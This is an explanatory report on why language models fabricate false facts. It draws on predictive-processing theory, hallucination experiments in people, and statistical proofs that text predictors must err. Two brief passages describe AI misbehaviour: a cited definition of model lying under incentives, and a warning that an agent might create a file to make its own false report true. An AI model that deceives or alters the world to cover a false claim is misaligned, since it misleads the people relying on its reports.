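# Is fabrication inherent to predictive systems? What predictive processing and clinical confabulation suggest about language models

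## What fabrication is and how a language model comes to produce it

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Chatbots like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, which sometimes fabricate. In this report, fabrication means specific, false content that a model produces without support and states as fact, such as a court case that never happened, a book nobody wrote, or the wrong birthday for a real person.

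*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) describes a small test in which three popular chatbots were asked what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT's answer was "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude's was an investment fund on the New York Stock Exchange, and DeepSeek's was "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were wrong, and none came with an admission of ignorance or a request for context. Such errors have become much rarer since the early models, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of over 100 independent experts, states that current systems still cannot reliably produce text free of false statements.

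### How a model produces text

A chatbot's reply comes out of a loop with four steps:

1. The program cuts the text it has so far into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns them into numbers.
2. The model, a large neural network, computes from those numbers a probability for every token in its vocabulary.
3. The program draws one token at random according to those probabilities.
4. It adds that token to the end of the text and starts again, until it draws a token that marks the end.

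Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate the loop with the opening "So long and thanks for". Their imagined model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. If the draw picks "all", the model computes new probabilities from the longer text, giving "the" 0.77 and "your" 0.17. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities at each step, so "all the" has a probability of 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. A setting called temperature adjusts the draw. At low values, likely tokens become even more likely and the output varies less.

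A language model answers questions the same way. After "Who wrote The Origin of Species?", a good model gives a high probability to "Charles", and after "Charles" to "Darwin", because its training text contained many questions followed by answers.

Two properties of the loop matter for fabrication. First, each token the model draws joins the text and is treated the same way as the user's words, so everything later builds on it. Second, the probabilities of the possible next tokens always add up to one, so the model always produces a token. It produces "I don't know" the same way as any other string of tokens, and only if it makes those words likely enough.

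The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion of them. Developers first set the weights by pretraining, in which the model repeatedly predicts the next token of existing text (more than 15 trillion tokens for that Llama model). At each position, the training program computes a penalty, called the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is about 0.8 if that probability was 0.44 and about 3.9 if it was 0.02. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes the loss as how "surprised" the model is. The program then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the penalty.

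This one procedure teaches the model grammar, some arithmetic and many facts, such as who wrote *A Room of One's Own*. But the penalty measures how well the model's predictions match the text, so training favors true statements only to the extent that the text is true.

In the next stage, post-training, developers train the model further on questions paired with good answers, and then use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The rewards may be based on human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, on an automatic check of the answer. Developers do this to make the model useful and truthful, and all the chatbots that the public uses have gone through this stage.

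After training, a model can draw on stored knowledge and in-context knowledge. Stored knowledge is spread across the model's weights, which are billions of numbers. In-context knowledge is in the text the model is given, such as the user's question, a pasted document, or a web page that a search tool has fetched. Jurafsky and Martin point out that a prompt changes the context and the network's activity without changing the weights. Grounding means tying the output to evidence outside the stored knowledge, usually by placing that evidence in the context.

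What a model learned in pretraining and the text it is given both feed into the same probabilities, and neither reliably overrides the other. Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, notes that models often ignore supplied text that conflicts with what they learned in pretraining. Supplied text can also displace what a model learned. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a model that can correctly name the director of *The Dark Knight* but is given an unrelated passage about medieval poetry before the question. It cites 2024 work by Cheng and colleagues in which added text, relevant or not, displaced the stored answer in over 60% of such cases across six models.

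### A made-up birthday

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for the birthday of the first author, Adam Tauman Kalai. They told it to give the day and month only if it knew them. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

The question calls for a date, and the model has learned from pretraining what dates look like, so tokens for numbers become likely and most others unlikely. If the question were about Einstein, one date would dominate because the training text repeats it so often. For Kalai, the text may give the date once or never, so the probability spreads over much of the calendar. If it spread evenly, each date would have a 1 in 365 chance, or about 0.3%. A different draw gives a different date, which fits the three answers.

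The user sees "15-06", which has the same form as a correct answer, but not the spread of probabilities that would have shown it was a guess.

The prompt offered a way to avoid answering, and post-training is supposed to make a model follow instructions. The reconstruction doesn't explain why declining still wasn't the most likely response, and explanations of fabrication differ mostly on this point.

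Language models invent more detail when a question allows a longer answer. When asked for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama gave three different titles and placed the work at Carnegie Mellon in 2002, Harvard in 2005 and MIT in 2007. All the titles and years were wrong.

Other false outputs look much like fabrications but have different causes. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* that grouping them together is unhelpful, and the definition of fabrication follows them in separating three cases.

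A model may repeat an error from its training data, such as a popular misconception. Its output then has support in the data, but that support is faulty. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* (de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues, 2026) calls such a model "misinformed".

Faulty reasoning is another kind of error, in which the model has the information it needs but mishandles it. Kalai and his co-authors also asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. In ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The word was in the prompt, but a model receives it as tokens like D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes its letters hard to count. A related model, DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and got 1. Trick questions can produce a similar failure. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, people and models may answer "two", even though they have the information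 that it was Noah. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) calls this a semantic illusion.

Deception also requires that the right answer be available to the model and that something favour a false one. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) defines the rate of hallucination as one minus the total probability that a model gives to correct answers. The rate of lying is the same quantity, measured on questions the model can answer, when instructions or incentives push towards falsehood. This definition of hallucination includes every ordinary wrong answer, so it is much broader than fabrication.

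These distinctions concern causes, and we can seldom identify the cause from a single output. A model that gives a wrong birthday might have invented it or copied a misprint from an obituary. Telling these apart takes repeated questioning, access to the training data or a look inside the network.

### Calibration, abstention and the monitoring of sources

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she gave a 70% chance of rain, and likewise for every other percentage. Similarly, a language model is calibrated if the probabilities it gives to claims match how often those claims are true. These probabilities may be implicit in the model's choice of tokens or stated in words ("I am 90% sure"), and the two can differ.

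A model can be well calibrated and still fabricate. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which days will be wet. Similarly, a model that gives each of 365 dates an equal chance of being a stranger's birthday is perfectly calibrated, but if it has to name a date, it will be wrong 364 times out of 365. Post-training can also make calibration worse. In OpenAI's 2023 tests, GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining, but less so after reinforcement learning.

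The right response in the birthday case is to abstain, either by declining to answer or by saying "I don't know." A model that always abstained would never fabricate, but it would also be useless, so the hard part is abstaining on the right questions.

People face a related problem with their memories. A woman on a train tries to remember whether she locked the front door or only thought about it. She can picture the key turning, but she isn't sure whether that happened this morning.

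Source monitoring is judging where remembered content came from, such as perception, hearsay, inference or imagination. Reality monitoring is the part of source monitoring that separates what a person perceived from what her own mind generated, as in the example of the locked door. Judging whether she read a news story or heard it from a neighbour is source monitoring but not reality monitoring, because both sources are external.

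According to the psychologist Marcia Johnson and her colleagues, who developed the theory, memories carry no label that gives their source, so people infer it from clues. *Monitoring what is real* gives the example of someone who remembers the sounds of a news story but no pictures, and so concludes that it came from the radio rather than television. Memories of real events tend to include more detail about sensations and surroundings. *The neural signature of reality‐monitoring* explains that memories of imagined events contain more traces of the mental work that produced them. The woman on the train therefore tries to recall the click of the lock or the cold of the handle. She may still get it wrong, because she has locked that door many times and may be remembering yesterday's click.

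A similar question applies to the date "15-06", which might have come from the prompt, from a fact repeated in the training text, or only from the general format of dates. Experiments are needed to determine whether anything in a language model distinguishes these sources.

### Hallucination, confabulation or fabrication

Most AI papers call confident false statements hallucinations. Farquhar and colleagues recount that machine learning researchers first used the word for filling in ungrounded details, which some did on purpose. It has never had an agreed definition, and *On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging* finds the existing definitions inconsistent and in places contradictory.

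Some clinicians dislike the term "hallucination" for another reason. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, point out that a hallucination in psychiatry is a sensory experience without an outside stimulus. A language model has no sensory experience, so they prefer "confabulation", the psychiatric term for producing incorrect narrative details without recognising that they are incorrect. Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024), in *Confabulation*, report two further arguments for the word: it is more considerate towards people with mental illness, and healthy people also confabulate when they reconstruct a memory.

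An obvious objection to the word "confabulation" is that it replaces one human metaphor with another. Smith and his co-authors reply that they attribute no human traits to models, and that a more precise metaphor can suggest better designs. This only partly answers the objection, because they define confabulation in their table as a false memory "not intended to deceive", which implies a memory and someone who could have intentions. De Boer and colleagues also favour the word, but they are more careful, limiting the likeness to observable behaviour and calling the underlying mechanisms fundamentally different.

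The term "confabulation" is also unclear within AI research, where it has two nearly opposite meanings. Farquhar and colleagues use it only for wrong answers that change with irrelevant details, such as the random seed used in sampling. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* reserves the term for wrong answers that stay the same even when the settings or prompt change.

Another reason not to apply the clinical word to models is that calling their errors confabulations suggests that they arise as patients' errors do, which is in dispute. Below, "confabulation" means a false memory or account that a patient gives with no intent to deceive, and it applies to models only in reports of a source that uses it that way. "Hallucination" has its medical meaning, except where a source or a benchmark applies it to models. The word used for model output is "fabrication", which can hint at dishonesty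 in everyday English but here implies no intent.

### Three explanations

There are three main accounts of why models fabricate, and more than one could be right. The first is that prediction itself causes fabrication, because any system built to predict will fill gaps in its evidence with whatever it has learned to expect. The second is that models have a weak check on where content came from, or none at all. This sort of check seems to fail in some brain-injured patients who sincerely report false memories. The third is that models have learned to guess, because training and testing reward a guess more than an admission of ignorance.

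## The case that prediction itself produces fabrication

The argument that prediction causes fabrication starts from predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its input and uses the errors in its predictions to correct itself. Its proponents explain some false perceptions and false memories as by-products of this process. A language model also works by prediction, so it might fabricate for the same reason.

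### How a predictive brain perceives

In the nineteenth century, Hermann von Helmholtz proposed that perception involves unconscious inference about what is causing our sensations. In the modern version, which the philosopher Andy Clark describes in *Surfing Uncertainty* (2016), the brain automatically tries to guess its sensory signals as they arrive, using what it already knows about the world. For example, a man walking downstairs in the dark expects one more step, and his foot hits the floor too soon. This mismatch, called a prediction error, prompts a better guess (he has reached the bottom). Over time, such errors also change what he expects of that staircase.

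The expectation he brought to the last step is a prior. The knowledge behind it is a generative model, meaning it can generate the signals it predicts. In most versions of the theory, this model has higher levels that predict things like words and objects, and lower levels that predict sounds and edges. Errors travel upwards to correct the levels above.

The neuroscientist Karl Friston gave the theory its most general mathematical form, the free-energy principle. As de Boer and colleagues summarise it, living things minimise their expected surprise over the long run. Surprise has the same definition as the cross-entropy loss in pretraining, with a sensory signal in place of the next token. In Friston's account, the brain can't compute surprise directly, so it minimises an upper bound on it. The likeness between predictive brains and language models is therefore more than a loose metaphor,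 at least in training.

Jakob Hohwy, another philosopher, calls his closely related view prediction error minimisation. The neuroscientist Anil Seth describes perception as "controlled hallucination", meaning that the brain generates what a person sees or hears and the senses constrain it. On this view, a person hallucinates in the ordinary medical sense when that control fails.

How much control the senses have depends on precision, the weight a signal gets according to its estimated reliability. Formally, precision is the inverse of variance, so a signal with a variance of 0.25 has a precision of 4. If the prior and the signal both follow bell curves, Bayes' rule combines them like this:

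posterior mean = (prior precision × prior mean + signal precision × signal) / (prior precision + signal precision)

The posterior is the system's estimate after it has taken the signal into account. Suppose a woman in a dark hall expects her phone to ring straight in front of her, at position 0, and this prediction has a precision of 4. The signal from her ears puts the sound 10 metres to the right, but the hall echoes, so the signal has a precision of only 1. The posterior is (4 × 0 + 1 × 10) / 5 = 2, and she hears the phone 2 metres to her right. Her estimate moves by a fifth of the prediction error because the signal has a fifth of the total precision.

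Now suppose the echo is so bad that the sound carries no information about direction. The signal precision is 0, and the result is (4 × 0 + 0 × 10) / 4 = 0, so she hears the phone exactly where she expected it. The case that prediction produces fabrication rests largely on the fact that the rule still returns an answer, the prior, when there is no evidence.

The same rule can produce a false perception in two ways when there is evidence. *Active Inference and Auditory Hallucinations* (2018) describes how the brains of people who hear voices may give too much precision to the expectation of a voice, or too little to the silence that contradicts it. In the phone example, either doubling the prior precision to 8 or halving the signal precision to 0.5 moves the perceived position from 2 metres to about 1.1.

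### Tones that nobody played

In the 1940s the psychologist D. G. Ellson showed that people can learn to hallucinate. If they repeatedly see something while hearing a sound, some come to hear the sound when only the sight is present. *Pavlovian conditioning-induced hallucinations result from overweighting of perceptual priors* (Powers, Mathys and Corlett, 2017) used this effect to test whether hallucinations come from strong priors.

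The researchers recruited 59 people: 15 with a psychotic illness who heard voices, 14 with a similar illness who didn't, 15 who heard voices every day but had no diagnosis, and 15 with neither voices nor a diagnosis. This design let them separate hallucinating from being ill.

Each participant listened for a faint tone in white noise while a checkerboard appeared on a screen. The researchers had already measured how loud the tone needed to be for that person to detect it. Early in the 360 trials they often played the tone at that level, so participants learned to expect it with the checkerboard. Later they used a fainter tone or none in more of the trials. They counted a report of a tone on a trial without one as a conditioned hallucination.

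All four groups had conditioned hallucinations. People who heard voices in daily life, whether or not they had a diagnosis, had more of them and were more confident in them. Voice-hearers differed from the other participants only when the tone was absent or so faint that a person would normally detect it a quarter of the time. The precision rule predicts this, since a prior matters most when the signal is weak.

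The arithmetic is similar for a yes-or-no judgement. *Refining mechanistic models of hallucinations for enhanced translatability* (Buck, Iigaya and Horga, 2025) uses a model in which the listener in effect multiplies her prior odds of a tone by the odds the evidence suggests. Suppose the noise on a silent trial favours "no tone" by 3 to 1. A listener with no expectation either way puts the chance of a tone at 25% and answers no. If she has learned that a tone comes with the checkerboard four times out of five, her prior odds are 4 to 1. The combined odds are then 4 to 3 in favour of a tone, a chance of about 57%, so she answers yes.

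Powers and colleagues fitted a more elaborate model to each person's answers. One parameter measures the weight of the prior relative to the evidence, where 1 means equal weight. This parameter was higher in voice-hearers than in the others, again regardless of diagnosis.

Participants might have reported a tone without hearing one. Brain scans are some evidence against this, because areas that respond to real tones were more active during conditioned hallucinations than when participants correctly reported no tone. But strongly expecting a tone might also activate those areas.

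Later studies found the same link, though it was often weaker. *Variables influencing conditioning-evoked hallucinations* (2022) cites a study with similar results in people at high risk of psychosis. Martin, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Individual threat-relevance accelerates belief-updating in conditioned hallucinations*, ran a version online with 447 people, using pictures of spiders or flowers in place of the checkerboard. People more prone to hallucinations in daily life reported more false tones and relied more on their priors, but the standardised effects were small (0.148 and 0.125). More anxious people instead relied more on their senses, even though anxiety and proneness to hallucinations tend to go together. Pictures of spiders didn't change the overall rate of false tones, though the researchers thought they might strengthen the effect.

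*Hallucinations and auditory-verbal signal detection studies* (Medcalf-Bell, Moseley and Barkus, 2026) pooled 15 experiments in which a total of 1,391 people listened for a voice in noise. People who hallucinated, or were prone to it, were more inclined to report a voice, by a little over half a standard deviation on average. But the results varied so much that a new experiment could plausibly find a small effect in the opposite direction.

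People might also readily report voices because they have a lax standard for deciding that a sound came from outside, even if their expectations are ordinary. This would be a failure of reality monitoring. Powers and his co-authors raise this possibility, but they found no significant difference between the groups in how well people's confidence tracked their accuracy, and in their model, the difference was in perception rather than in the decision to respond. These results favour strong priors, but a model fitted to yes-or-no answers is indirect evidence about what someone heard.

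Researchers also disagree about whether hallucinations involve strong priors. *The Predictive Coding Account of Psychosis* (2018) reviews evidence for a nearly opposite view, in which the brain fails to turn down signals from a person's own inner speech, so priors are too weak relative to those signals. *Multisensory perceptual and causal inference is largely preserved in medicated post-acute individuals* (2024) notes that direct comparisons with healthy people have sometimes found that people with schizophrenia rely too little on priors.

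"Strong prior" can mean several things. One natural reading is that a listener is slow to revise her expectations. When Buck et al. simulated such a listener, she reported no more false tones than normal and was no more confident in them. The simulation matched the human data only when she also started out expecting a signal too often, so that slow learning preserved the mistake. This fits some experiments cited in *Hallucination Proneness is Linked to Over-Reliance on Internal Priors for Noisy Speech* (2026), which suggest that hallucination-prone people may generally expect to hear speech in noise, rather than being unusually sensitive to what an experimenter teaches them.

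These experiments are fairly good evidence that expectation can produce a perception with no stimulus, even in healthy people. They are weaker evidence that prediction makes such errors common. If the theory is right, everyone in the study by Powers and his co-authors had a predictive brain, yet some reported far fewer false tones than others.

### Remembering by prediction

A made-up book title is more like a false memory than a false perception, so predictive theories of memory are more relevant to language models. They go back at least to the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who asked students to recall a story called "The War of the Ghosts" after various intervals. The students changed the story to fit what they already knew, and a later replication found that major distortions grew more common with time.

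Spens and Burgess (2026), in *Hippocampo-neocortical interaction as compressive retrieval-augmented generation*, built a computer model of how this might happen. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program finds relevant stored text and gives it to a language model before the model answers. In their model, the store represents the hippocampus, a brain structure that records particular events. The language model, usually Mistral 7B, represents the neocortex, which holds general knowledge.

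The model remembers a story in three steps:

1. It compresses the story into a gist, a list of numbers that takes up the space of a single token.
2. It works out which phrases are hardest to predict from the gist, and stores some of those phrases with it.
3. To recall the story, it gives the gist and the phrases to the language model, which writes the story out again and fills in whatever is missing.

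One of the 500 stories was about Jane, who overslept on the first day of a new job, arrived an hour late and made a poor impression. When the program stored only the gist, the recalled version also had Jane struggling to find the office building and getting lost. Nothing in the story supported these details, but they are plausible for someone who is late on their first day.

Storing a few surprising phrases as well made recall more accurate, and storing the whole text made it more accurate still but took much more space. On this account, false details arise because the brain saves space by storing an incomplete record. They increase with time because the brain later trains its general knowledge on its own reconstructions of events. Spens and Burgess call the result an "approximation of an approximation".

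They also showed that the additions come from what the network learned earlier. They trained copies of it on Wikipedia articles about different subjects, and then on Bartlett's story. The copy trained on health articles added a doctor who bandaged a wounded man, and the copy trained on sport had the men playing football.

The simulation also reproduced a more specific human error. People who watch a video that stops too early often remember more than they saw, and people who watch one that runs past its natural ending often forget the extra part. The model did the same with short stories. One story broke off while a guitarist called Jake was auditioning for a band, and in the model's recalled version the band accepted him.

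Spens and Burgess's simulation shows that a predictor working from an incomplete record can produce human-like distortions without damage or a motive to mislead. Because a language model does the reconstructing, the results can't be independent evidence that brains resemble one, and Spens and Burgess say they don't claim that language models mirror the brain.

### The extension to language models

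*I Think, Therefore I Hallucinate* (Barros, 2025) makes the boldest argument from brains to machines. Barros hypothesises that hallucination is inherent in any system, biological or artificial, that predicts and generalises from incomplete data. Barros argues that a system that never hallucinated would also never infer, imagine or innovate. The argument rests on a review of 75 articles, 35 about humans and 40 about AI, and includes no experiment.

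The precision rule has a parallel in language models, where the prior is what the model learned in pretraining and the signal is the text in its context. A question about a stranger's birthday provides almost no signal about the date, so the model relies on what dates usually look like.

However, Barros uses "hallucination" for several kinds of error, including illusions, false beliefs and invented sources. A system that makes inferences will almost certainly get some wrong, but it fabricates only if it also states its guess as fact. A detective who names the wrong suspect hasn't fabricated anything if she calls it a hunch. A system can likewise be creative while labelling its guesses as guesses, so Barros's trade-off between hallucination and imagination applies much more to error than to fabrication.

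Barros's conclusion is also weaker than the hypothesis. Barros writes that hallucinations arise when the predictive engine "lacks robust corrective signals" and recommends better grounding and calibration. If that is right, the lack of correction explains hallucinations at least as much as prediction does.

The psychiatrists and neuroscientists De Boer and colleagues make a more careful version of the case, calling errors in minds and machines "features of systems built to predict and explain". Their best example is Whisper, OpenAI's speech-to-text program, which sometimes writes down words that nobody spoke. It does this more often when there is no speech or the speaker articulates poorly. People show a similar pattern. Their odds of auditory hallucinations rise by a factor of about 1.02 for each decibel of hearing loss, so a loss of 30 decibels would multiply the odds by about 1.8.

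Whisper fits the theory better than a chatbot does, because it receives something like a sensory signal, which can weaken. But de Boer and her co-authors point out that Whisper doesn't implement Bayesian inference or minimise free energy. Hallucinated voices may arise when the brain fails to tag inner speech as its own, and Whisper has no inner speech to mislabel. It computes which words most likely go with a sound, and when the sound is uninformative, the regularities in its training data determine the output.

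They are equally cautious about chatbots, which lack the episodic memory and executive control that break down in patients. They also compare temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks tokens, to dopamine, which some theorists think regulates precision in the brain, but they call the likeness only functional. Even the functional likeness is fairly weak, because precision determines how evidence and expectation combine, whereas temperature only sharpens or flattens the probabilities after the model has combined everything. Lowering the temperature doesn't supply missing evidence. When Spens and Burgess had their model always pick the most likely token, it added fewer words that weren't in Bartlett's story but still distorted the story.

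### Prediction comes with a measure of uncertainty

Bayes' rule gives a variance as well as a mean, and the step from "prediction fills gaps" to "prediction produces confident inventions" ignores the variance. The posterior precision is the sum of the prior and signal precisions. For the woman who heard the phone 2 metres to her right, it is 4 + 1 = 5, so the variance is 0.2. When the signal carries no information, the rule returns her prior, but the variance is still 0.25, as it was before the phone rang, which shows that she has learned nothing.

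Suppose instead that she had no idea where her phone was. Her prior might still centre on 0, but with a precision of 0.01, or a standard deviation of 10 metres. With no usable signal, her best single guess would be "straight ahead". Her full answer would be "straight ahead, give or take 10 metres", which in a hall of ordinary size amounts to "I don't know". She would be fabricating only if she gave the guess without the margin of error.

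Under the theory, a system can become falsely confident, but only if it misestimates precision. Doubling the prior precision and halving the signal precision both moved the woman's estimate of the phone's position to 1.1 metres, but they affect her certainty differently. The inflated prior cuts the variance from 0.2 to about 0.11, so she becomes surer of a worse answer. The weakened signal raises it to about 0.22, so she becomes slightly less sure. A strong-prior hallucination is therefore a fault in how the system weighs its information, and a predictive system without that fault would estimate its own uncertainty roughly correctly.

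A language model can fabricate without any such fault. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 365 possible birthdays represents its ignorance correctly, and GPT-4's good calibration after pretraining suggests that prediction can leave a model with usable uncertainty. In conditioned hallucination, the voice-hearers seem to have relied too heavily on their priors, but the model's probabilities may be fine, with the uncertainty lost only when the program draws a single date.

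Some examples from Spens and Burgess illustrate that prediction and confident invention are only loosely connected. When they asked their simulated neocortex about three stories it hadn't yet learned, it invented an answer about one, hedged about another and abstained on the third. Asked what six-year-old Ava wanted to learn, it answered that she wanted to learn to ride a bike, but in the story she wanted to learn to swim. Asked why Jane was late, it suggested traffic, but added that this was a common reason in the absence of further context. Asked what happened to Eric's wife, it replied that the story didn't include this.

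A system that has to answer must give its best guess, but the obligation to answer comes from outside the prediction, since a text predictor can also produce "I don't know". The difficulty may lie in what the model predicts. People who don't know a stranger's birthday rarely write that they don't, so text about birthdays mostly contains dates. A good predictor of such text would learn to supply a date, even if it spread its probabilities over many possible dates. This argument is about predicting human writing and doesn't carry over to every predictive system. The formal proofs that a text predictor must make some errors also don't settle whether it must state those errors as fact.

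### Correction by the world

A predictive brain also gets constant feedback. The man on the stairs was wrong for a fraction of a second, until he felt the floor. A language model gets similar feedback in pretraining, where each real token shows how wrong its last prediction was. This feedback stops when the model writes, because the next token it receives comes from its own probabilities and so can't show that the model was wrong about the world.

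*Generating meaning* (Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues, 2024), co-written by Friston and Clark, argues that generative AI learns "passive" models. A living thing must predict and control how its own actions will affect its senses. It can therefore intervene in the world to test its best models, which is essential for genuine understanding, according to the paper. Two of the leading proponents of predictive processing thus treat language models as a different kind of predictor from brains, so it is awkward to cite their theory as proof that the two must fail alike.

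Their argument belongs to active inference, which *A tale of two densities* (2019) distinguishes from other predictive theories. In active inference, an organism can reduce prediction error by changing its beliefs or by acting. Someone who expects a cup to be full and sees that it's empty can accept that it's empty, fill it, or pick it up to check. A model writing from stored knowledge can't look for evidence in this way.

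The lack of constant correction is a weaker explanation of fabrication than it appears, because people aren't constantly corrected about everything either. If someone misremembers a childhood holiday, nothing in front of them will contradict the memory. The false details in Bartlett's experiment survived for the same reason. A language model that answers from its weights is in much the same position as a person recalling the distant past, yet most people can still say that they don't remember. Contact with the world may have taught them when to trust their memories, but it isn't correcting them at the moment of recall.

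Some models are also much less passive than they were. Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023) argued in *Predictive Minds* that language models already fitted active inference, except that they lacked a tight feedback loop between acting in the world and perceiving the results. They expected that the loop might soon close. Models that work as agents now search the web, run programs and read what comes back. An agent whose code calls a function that doesn't exist gets an error message within seconds and can try something else. The message signals a prediction error in a plain sense, and the agent's own action produced it.

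The loop is still narrower than an animal's. The error message enters the agent's context but usually doesn't change its weights, so the correction may last only as long as the task. According to Clark, the same errors also drive learning in a brain. The agent must also take enough account of the new evidence, and Augenstein notes that models often don't. Kulveit and colleagues warn that a closed loop might also give a model a drive to reduce prediction error by changing the world. For example, an agent that had wrongly reported that a file exists could create the file.

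The biggest gap is that an agent gets feedback only on what it tests. An agent that fixes its code after an error message may still add a made-up reference to the accompanying report, and it will get no sign of the mistake unless it looks the reference up. In writing that reference, it is as passive as the chatbots Pezzulo and his co-authors had in mind.

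## Statistical proofs that a text predictor must err, and what they leave open

Predictive processing suggests that a predictor will sometimes be wrong, but doesn't specify how often. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves that a language model whose probabilities match its training text well enough must produce false statements at or above a certain rate, even if everything in that text is true.

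Probabilities that predict text well can produce false statements when a program uses them to write. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. People often post sentences like this, so a phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is working well. But a program that writes by drawing from the same probabilities will describe meals that never happened.

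The proof covers only arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from a rule, such as what someone ate or when she was born. A model can learn the rule behind systematic facts, such as 17 being less than 252,395, so there is no statistical reason for it to get them wrong.

### Judging statements and producing them

In their 2026 paper in *Nature*, Kalai and colleagues extended the result to models that receive questions and can answer "I don't know". Their proof compares producing statements with the seemingly easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid.

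Imagine a test in which half the items are valid statements from the same source as the training text. The "source" here is an endless supply of true text, of which the training text is a sample. The other half are errors, picked at random from all the plausible ones. Any language model can take this test without extra training. A program computes the probability that the model gives to each statement, and labels the statement valid if that probability is above a threshold of 1 divided by the number of plausible errors. Theorem 1 of the paper relates the result of this test to the errors the model makes when it writes:

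error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

- The error rate is the probability that the model produces an error when it writes.
- The misclassification rate is the share of test items that get the wrong label.
- V is the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors, and the bars mean "the number of". For one person's birthday, V contains the right date and "I don't know", and E contains the other 364 dates, so |V|/|E| is 2/364, or about 0.005.
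- δ (delta) measures miscalibration. It is the difference between two totals for the statements above the threshold: the probability the model gives them, and the probability they have in the source.

The proof considers errors that the model labels valid and valid statements that it labels as errors. The model labels an error valid only if it gives that error a probability above 1/|E|. That error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, so the model writes it more than twice as often as it appears in the test.

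If valid statements with the wrong label make up 10% of the test, they make up 20% of the source, because only half the test consists of valid statements. If δ is zero, the model must also give 20% of its probability to statements below the threshold. The valid statements among these can receive very little of that probability, because there are at most |V| of them and each gets at most 1/|E|. The rest goes to errors.

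For example, a model asked for the birthday of someone absent from the training text might spread its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date then gets 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model labels every date invalid. This is correct for the false dates but wrong for the true one, which makes up half the test. No statement is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The theorem gives a minimum error rate of 2 × 0.5 − 0.005 − 0, or about 99.5%, and the actual rate is 364/365, or about 99.7%.

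Kalai and his co-authors expect δ to be small after pretraining. If it weren't, multiplying the probabilities above the threshold by some factor, then rescaling all probabilities to add up to one, would reduce the cross-entropy loss. Training tends to make such easy improvements. A small δ is also a weak requirement, since even a model that gives every statement the same probability would meet it.

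The proof does not depend on neural networks or on producing text one word at a time. Kalai and colleagues stress that it applies to any system that developers fit to a distribution of text and then use to generate more. It is the most precise support for the view that prediction causes errors, but it covers only systems that write by sampling from their predictions, and there are other ways to use a prediction.

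### Facts that appear once

For arbitrary facts, the misclassification rate depends on how much the training text leaves out. The Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 building on an idea of Alan Turing's, measures this from the training text alone.

Suppose the text contains 1,000 statements of birthdays, 800 about famous people who each appear several times and 200 about people who each appear only once. To estimate the chance that the next birthday statement from the same source will be about someone new, we can remove one of the 1,000 at random and treat it as the next one. It is about someone new only if it is one of the 200, because everyone else still appears in the remaining statements. The estimate is therefore 200/1,000, or 20%.

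The minimum error rate follows in four steps:

1. About 20% of the birthday statements in the source concern people whose birthdays the training text doesn't contain.
2. For these people, the model has no basis for telling the true date from a false one. As Kalai and colleagues put it in their proof, we could equally imagine someone drawing the missing birthdays at random after training has ended. On average the model misclassifies half of this part of the test.
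3. The misclassification rate is therefore at least about 10%.
4. Theorem 1 doubles this, so at least about 20% of the birthdays the model produces will be wrong.

"About" is needed because the full bound also subtracts 2/364, δ and a term for chance variation in the sample, (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. If δ is zero, the guaranteed minimum is about 19% for a billion examples and under 8% for a million. For 1,000 examples, there is no guarantee.

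The errors in the bound concern people who are missing from the training text. Singletons only indicate how many such people there are, and a model may well memorise a birthday that it has seen once. Kalai and his co-authors describe an artificial model that memorises every birthday in its training text. For everyone else, it abstains as often as the source does and otherwise picks a date at random. This model has a δ of zero and an error rate close to the singleton rate, so nobody could prove a much higher minimum.

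The bound is consistent with the fact that models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong. Most capitals appear many times in any large body of text, so their singleton rate is close to zero and the bound requires no errors.

Invented references are among the most notorious fabrications, but they are harder to explain. Authors and publishers want people to notice their work, so a real book or article usually appears in several places, such as catalogues, CVs and other articles' references. Kalai and Vempala therefore conclude that inventing references is not statistically necessary. They suspect that models lack the capacity to store so many titles alongside everything else.

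In *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, Guo and Li (2026) treat memorising random facts as deciding which items belong to a set when there isn't enough memory to list them all. They proved that, even with perfect data and optimal training, the most efficient use of that memory gives some false items high confidence, instead of forgetting some facts or abstaining. Their setting is idealised, but this kind of error could be harder to detect than a wrong guess at an unknown birthday, because the model is confident in the falsehood and its probabilities might not reveal the problem.

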